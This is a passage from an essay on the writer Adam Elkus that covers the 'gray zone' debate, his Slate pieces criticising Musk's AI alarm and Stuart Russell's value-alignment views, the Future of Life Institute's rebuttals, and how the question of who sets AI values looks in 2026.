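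By then the term was in official use. Milevski counted 12 uses in the 2022 US National Defense Strategy, and Congress had ordered the intelligence agencies to produce a list of definitions. The National Intelligence Council's *Updated IC Gray Zone Lexicon* (2024) has a paragraph headed "Old Concept, New Name" and acknowledges that analysts had applied the term to everything from nuclear weapons development to intellectual property theft. It also reports that Western researchers had misread Chinese and Russian strategists, who were mostly writing about what they took to be Western strategies. Elkus had suspected something similar. But the council also judged that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were increasingly running gray zone campaigns, as Mazarr had argued.

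Scholars were still disputing the concept in 2025. Skov (2025), in *Into the Grey*, used cases going back to China's Han Empire to show that the behaviour was not new, while Fitton (2025), in *Gray Zone Geopolitics*, asked whether the US military should abandon the term. It was still in common use in 2026, when Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan, U.S. must counter China gray-zone pressure* reported a Stanford scholar's warning that this pressure could set off a crisis. Its meaning still varies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Gray Zone Attacks Against U.S. Allies and Partners* (2026) defines the attacks as "deliberate but deniable acts of violence", whereas the campaigns Mazarr described relied mostly on non-military tools.

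Maxwell now wants to retire the term, but for a different reason than Elkus, who thought it made ordinary coercion sound exotic. In *Stop Calling It the "Gray Zone"*, published in May 2026, Maxwell argued that it makes Chinese aggression sound ambiguous and gives democracies an excuse to hesitate. He prefers the words Philippine officials use: illegal, coercive, aggressive and deceptive. Those words make it clearer who is at fault, but analysts who use them still have to work out how far China intends to go.

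## Slate articles on AI risk and human values, and what followed

A year before the gray zone dispute, Elkus had objected to loose language about AI. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, took a question about AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014. According to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares AI research to satanic ritual*, Musk guessed that AI was probably our biggest existential threat and said he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight, perhaps at the international level. Then he said that "we're summoning the demon". Emerj's *This Might Be the Real Tragedy About Elon Musk's Fears* quotes him as adding that, in the stories, the man with the pentagram and the holy water is always sure he can control the demon.

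Elon Musk's comparison of AI to summoning a demon got more attention than his call for regulators. Fortune used the comparison in a headline on 27 October, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (2014), and Elkus replied in Slate around Halloween. Subrealism's blog post of 16 November, *don't fear artificial intelligence?* (2014), reproduces several paragraphs of the reply.

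### Alarm and helplessness

Elkus accused Musk of fuelling a technopanic, or public alarm about a technology out of proportion to the evidence. The alarm could lead to bad regulation, but Elkus worried more about its effect on ordinary users. Many people already find computers a chore or a mystery and call a specialist when something breaks. Elkus described this as learned helplessness, psychologists' term for when people stop trying because they have learned that their efforts make no difference.

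People who think of AI as a demon have little reason to learn how it works, so they become worse at judging it, both in daily life and when they vote on technology policy. Elkus compared Musk to the village elder in an old horror film who sends the villagers up the hill with pitchforks. He thought Musk should have been helping people understand the "white-collar robot" that might soon join their workplace. He still agreed with Musk that AI "can't be left purely to the programmers".

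The reposted paragraphs contain no evidence that alarm makes people feel helpless, though the claim is plausible. Musk's own alarm led him to give $10 million a few months later to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, for research on AI safety. People who had not abandoned science also used supernatural language, contrary to what Elkus implied. The MIT Press Reader's *A Demon in a Box?* describes a 1977 conference at which AI pioneers, including Marvin Minsky and Herbert Simon, began the history of their field with the Greek god Hephaestus and the golem of Jewish legend.

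The article also deals more with the effects of Musk's warning than with whether it was true. Elkus did say that AI had an unfortunate history of falling short of expectations. But if the danger is real, a badly worded warning may still be better than none. Emerj cited Elkus among the critics with something to add, and worried that the two camps would care more about winning than about finding out who was right.

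### "How to Be Good"

Elkus returned to the subject on 20 April 2016 with *How to Be Good*, an article about value alignment, the effort to make an AI system's goals and behaviour fit human values. The article appeared in Future Tense, a project that Slate ran with Arizona State University and New America, where Elkus was a fellow. In it, Elkus (2016) criticised the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose textbook had supplied the definition of an agent in Elkus's first War on the Rocks article on AI.

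Elkus took Russell's view from a 2015 interview with Quanta magazine. Russell had said that people's actions reveal their values, so a machine could learn most of those values by observing people and studying what they write and film. There would still be "bits and pieces" that the machine didn't understand or that people disagreed about. But if the machine got the basics right, engineers should be able to prove that it could not be very harmful. Where values conflicted, the machine should "err on the side of doing nothing".

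Elkus first asked whose behaviour the machine would observe. The psychologists Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan had shown that many supposedly universal findings came from experiments in WEIRD societies (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and did not hold elsewhere. A machine that learned politeness by watching Californians might wrongly treat their habits as universal.

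Decades earlier, the most advanced AI programs had been expert systems, which reason from facts and rules written down by specialists. In the Slate example, the fact is that Future Tense is a technology blog, and the rule is that you should read every new post on it. From these, the program concludes that you should read a new post when it appears. Building such a system meant questioning specialists and writing down what they knew, which led people to ask how much of human knowledge anyone could write down.

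Sociologists took an interest because the answer would tell them something about people. In 1985 Steve Woolgar called for a "sociology of machines", reasoning that successful AI would support the philosophers who thought human behaviour followed describable rules. In 1990 Harry Collins questioned whether it did, arguing that every community has the kind of tacit knowledge that Elkus credited to soldiers in 2014. He held that computers can act intelligently only to the degree that humans act mechanically.

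Much of what people do is not mechanical in this sense. Collins called activities such as voting, greeting, praying and writing a love letter "polymorphic", because the right way to do them depends on what a society expects. A nod is enough to greet a colleague in the corridor but would be an odd way to greet a brother back from a war. No list of movements defines a greeting, but anyone who grew up in the society can usually tell when one has gone wrong.

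Elkus also concluded from Collins that computers get their abilities from the people around them. A robot that looks after elderly people in Japan behaves acceptably only because its programmers understand Japanese society. Elkus therefore found it circular to talk about machines learning "human values" as if the values came from nowhere in particular.

The history weakens Russell's case less than Elkus thought. Collins's argument applies most strongly to expert systems, because someone has to state their rules and people can't state tacit knowledge. Russell proposed to skip that step by having the machine learn from examples, much as a child learns to greet people without a rulebook. But the examples still come from some community, so Elkus's first question remains.

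Elkus ended with politics, arguing that supporters of Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders would disagree about much of what a machine should value, and asking what gave well-off Western scientists the right to decide. The harder problem, which Elkus thought data and algorithms could not settle, was which people "ought to have the social, political, and economic power" to make AI obey their values.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a robot in a care home has learned exactly how ten residents feel about music in the common room. Six enjoy it and would gain 1 point each, while four hate it and would lose 2 points each. A majority vote favours music by six to four. Adding up the points favours silence, because music would bring a total gain of 6 and a total loss of 8. If the robot follows Russell's advice to do nothing, a quiet room stays quiet, and the music continues if the radio is already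 on. Even though the robot is right about everyone's values, somebody still has to choose the rule for combining them.

### Russell's position

Russell had set out the idea in a short essay for Edge, an online magazine in which scientists write for general readers. He explained that AI researchers usually build machines to maximise expected utility. For each action, the machine scores the possible outcomes, multiplies each score by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the highest total. Researchers had worked hard on the maximising but had left it to others to decide the scores. Russell thought this was a mistake, because a machine that is excellent at maximising the wrong thing will make terrible decisions. A machine whose only goal is to make paper clips may try to turn all the matter it can reach into paper clips.

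He suggested inverse reinforcement learning as one remedy. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies the rewards and the machine searches for behaviour that earns them. In the inverse method, the machine observes someone, assumes that they are pursuing some reward, and works out what reward would explain their actions. A robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning learns that the owner values coffee in some circumstances, but the robot does not come to want coffee.

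This is harder than it sounds because the same behaviour can have several explanations. The owner may want the caffeine or only a hot drink, and the robot can't tell which until the coffee runs out. People also do things they regret. Russell conceded that humans are "inconsistent, irrational, and weak-willed" and that their values show "regional variations".

He was still optimistic, for five reasons. There is plenty of data about what people do and, just as important, about what other people think of it. Machines can share what they learn. Companies that want to sell domestic robots have a strong incentive to get this right. Learning values doesn't seem intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works. Engineers could also make the machine cautious and initially very unsure what people want, so that it would consult people and study their history and literature at length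 before doing anything serious.

The first four reasons are about whether a machine can learn values, which was not Elkus's main question. The last is closer to his question, since a machine that consults people might discover that they disagree. But Russell described this consultation as finding out what "we" want, and the people in the care home do not all want the same thing.

Elkus also charged that Russell's talk of tradeoffs and value functions assumed that a machine should be "an artificial utilitarian". This confuses utility functions with utilitarianism. A utility function only ranks outcomes, and it can give a broken promise a very low score. Utilitarianism is the moral view that the right action is the one that produces the most total welfare. A robot with one owner could have a utility function and follow any morality the owner liked. The charge is fairer when the machine serves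 many people, because adding up their scores, as in the care home, is a utilitarian way to decide. The philosopher John Tasioulas has since made a more careful version of the complaint in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, which argued that the ethics of AI relies too heavily on maximising the satisfaction of preferences, and that the procedures people use to decide matter as well as the results.

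### The Future of Life Institute's replies

The Future of Life Institute published a rebuttal six days after the article appeared, Ariel Conn's *When AI Journalism Goes Bad* (2016). Conn agreed that it will be difficult to teach human values to a machine when societies differ about them, but she accused Elkus of "shoddy research" and of inventing a position for Russell to attack it.

Conn was right that Elkus relied on a single interview. Three months before the Slate article, Russell gave a talk at the CERN physics laboratory in which he listed "values differ across individuals and cultures" among the "obvious difficulties" of alignment. Elkus could easily have found this talk, and it makes his claim that Russell hoped to "sidestep these social questions" unfair.

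But the charge that Elkus fabricated Russell's position goes too far. Elkus quoted Russell's admission that people disagree among themselves and his advice on what a machine should do when values conflict, so readers could see that Russell knew about the problem. Elkus's mistake was to treat a brief interview answer as all Russell had to say.

Conn also mocked the suggestion that Russell should "brush up on his A.I. history", pointing out that Russell had co-written the field's standard textbook and implying that Elkus didn't know this. Elkus had cited that textbook in 2014. The history he meant was also mostly sociology, which a computer scientist could easily have missed, though the remark about Russell was still needlessly rude. Elkus cared about this kind of precedent, and in December 2015 he had warned against treating machine decision-making as unprecedented in *The Importance of History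 in Technology and Security Policy Analysis* (Elkus, 2015).

Another dispute concerned *The Birth of a Nation*, the 1915 film that glorifies the Ku Klux Klan. Elkus had asked whether learning from cultural products meant that a machine "could learn about American race relations" by watching it. Conn wrote that Elkus imagined a machine learning from this film alone, which Elkus had not said. Conn still answered the question well. The machine could watch every film, read the reviews, and follow how public reactions changed over the years, and it would then learn that many people now find the film repellent. But audiences in 1915 flocked to it, and the record of reactions doesn't specify how much weight to give theirs. Giving them none, as most people would, is a moral judgment about the data.

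Conn also misread Elkus's complaint about well-off Western scientists as a claim that Russell had no right to work on the problem. Elkus had asked what gave such people the right to decide how machines develop human values, and whether everyone should have a say. Conn's own answer is that societies, governments and a robot's owners will have to decide, but it doesn't cover what happens when they disagree.

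The Future of Life Institute also carried a milder reply, *Too smart for our own good?*, by Matt Scherer, who wrote a blog on law and AI. Scherer complained of "strawmen and snide comments" but thought Elkus had "inadvertently" made some good points. He added examples of people who reject utilitarianism, from the individualist Ayn Rand to Pope John Paul II, and recalled that after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman prayed for God's guidance in using the atomic bomb. Scherer wrote that billions of people would expect religion to count in a machine's ethics, and that few of them attend conferences on AI safety.

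Scherer thought that Russell and Elkus disagreed less than Elkus supposed. Russell had often distinguished getting a machine to understand human values from getting it to care about them, and he spent more time on the second. The correction is useful because a machine could understand everyone's values perfectly and still pursue something else. *How to Be Good* barely addresses that danger, which was Russell's main worry.

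### Who sets the values in 2026

Chatbots have since weakened the argument that machines can't follow conventions that depend on tacit knowledge. They learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and they can write a tactful condolence letter although nobody gave them a complete set of rules for tact. They can also write a love letter, one of Collins's examples. Collins could reply that a love letter is more than its wording, and that one from a program with no stake in the relationship isn't really a love letter. But that is different from claiming that a computer can't follow the convention. Chatbots also support Elkus's other use of Collins, since they learned tact entirely from text that people wrote.

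Sociologists now have much more to study than Woolgar did. In *Field Theory*, Nelson (2026) argued that social scientists should study AI systems in their own right. Nelson also expected these systems to change how social science works.

Elkus's question about power has become a practical one. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, and OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec. Each company's own staff write its document. Both companies have experimented with asking members of the public for their views, but the companies decide what to do with the answers.

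Governments want a say too. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts how Anthropic refused to let the US government use its product for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control, and how OpenAI and other companies quickly stepped in. On 27 February 2026 Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute responded that people's safety and rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and called on lawmakers to act. A decade after its dispute with Elkus, the institute made an argument about power that Elkus could have endorsed. Anthropic and the government disagreed over what a customer may do with a model, not over the model's own values. But their dispute illustrates a limit of alignment research, because even if Anthropic's engineers had matched their model perfectly to the company's values, the government could have gone to a competitor.

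Other researchers have moved towards similar views. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, wrote that the debate over whether algorithms can be fair "misses the mark", because their statistical properties reveal little about what happens to people once an organisation uses them. The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325* introduces a paper by Joe Edelman and others on "full stack alignment", the idea that people must align institutions and AI systems together. Engineers can evidently help solve the problem Elkus described, although not alone.

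### Is it still a technopanic?

The 2014 complaint about alarm has held up less well. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) applied the same word, "technopanic", to the warnings of 2023 and 2024. They quoted a definition of technopanics as "intense public, political, and academic responses" to media or technologies. That definition doesn't require the response to be excessive, so even justified alarm would qualify. The word is a criticism only if the alarm exceeds the evidence, so anyone who uses it as one has to examine the evidence.

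Unlike Musk's demon metaphor, Russell's Edge essay gave people an argument to examine. It described how a capable machine could cause harm by pursuing a goal that doesn't match what people want. Russell thought the result could be "species-ending" if the machine were more capable than humans. Someone who disagrees can dispute whether engineers will build such machines or get the goals wrong.

AI's record of disappointment was a fair reason for doubt in 2014, but it is a poor one now that AI systems can do so much more. Russell had already warned against that kind of confidence with the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who declared that nobody would ever find a feasible way to extract atomic energy. Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilárd conceived the nuclear chain reaction. "Technopanic" is therefore no longer a reasonable description of the warnings as a whole, even if it still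 fits some of the people giving them, though none of this shows that a takeover will happen.

The public also hasn't reacted quite as Elkus feared, because people haven't given up on controlling AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which favours regulation, reported that three-quarters of US adults wanted strong regulation of AI development, preferably like the oversight of medicines. People can, however, want rules for something they don't understand.

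In an interview with Salon (2026), the writer Cory Doctorow borrows the term "centaur" for a person assisted by a machine, much as the Pentagon had in the strategy Elkus wrote about in 2015. Doctorow sees the main danger in the "reverse centaur", a person directed by a machine, such as an Uber or Amazon worker managed by algorithms. His concern is closer to Elkus's question about who holds power than to Musk's demon, though a person could reasonably worry about both.

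### After April 2016

Elkus also wrote a much longer essay on AI values, apparently in 2016, which Sonya Mann quoted in the newsletter Exolymph. In the passages she quoted, Elkus repeated that any engineered system is a product of its social context, but he described the technical problem more precisely than he had in Slate. If a system learns values from loosely structured experience, someone has to bias it towards the "correct" messages and away from the others. Conn's plan to show the machine every film and every review has the same problem.

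Mann agreed about social context but was more interested in what would happen if computers could go beyond human purposes, a possibility that Elkus "perhaps" dismissed. She said a machine that learns from its own past would be harder to correct. She also pointed out that companies choose what their programs optimise, and that users never get to ask for anything other than the company's business goals. That qualifies Russell's hope that economic incentives would solve the problem, since a company has most reason to satisfy whoever pays. Mann herself thought the interests of companies and users overlapped enough to create great economic value.

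The Ribbonfarm author page, *About Adam Elkus*, lists two essays on strategy from around the end of the fellowship period. One is the 2017 essay in which Elkus recalled how their plans for college collapsed. The other, "The Strategy of (Subversive) Conflict", is about manipulation, which Elkus defined as influencing people by changing their viewpoint without caring whether the change is "true or desirable". It is unclear whether Elkus's view of AI risk changed as the technology improved.
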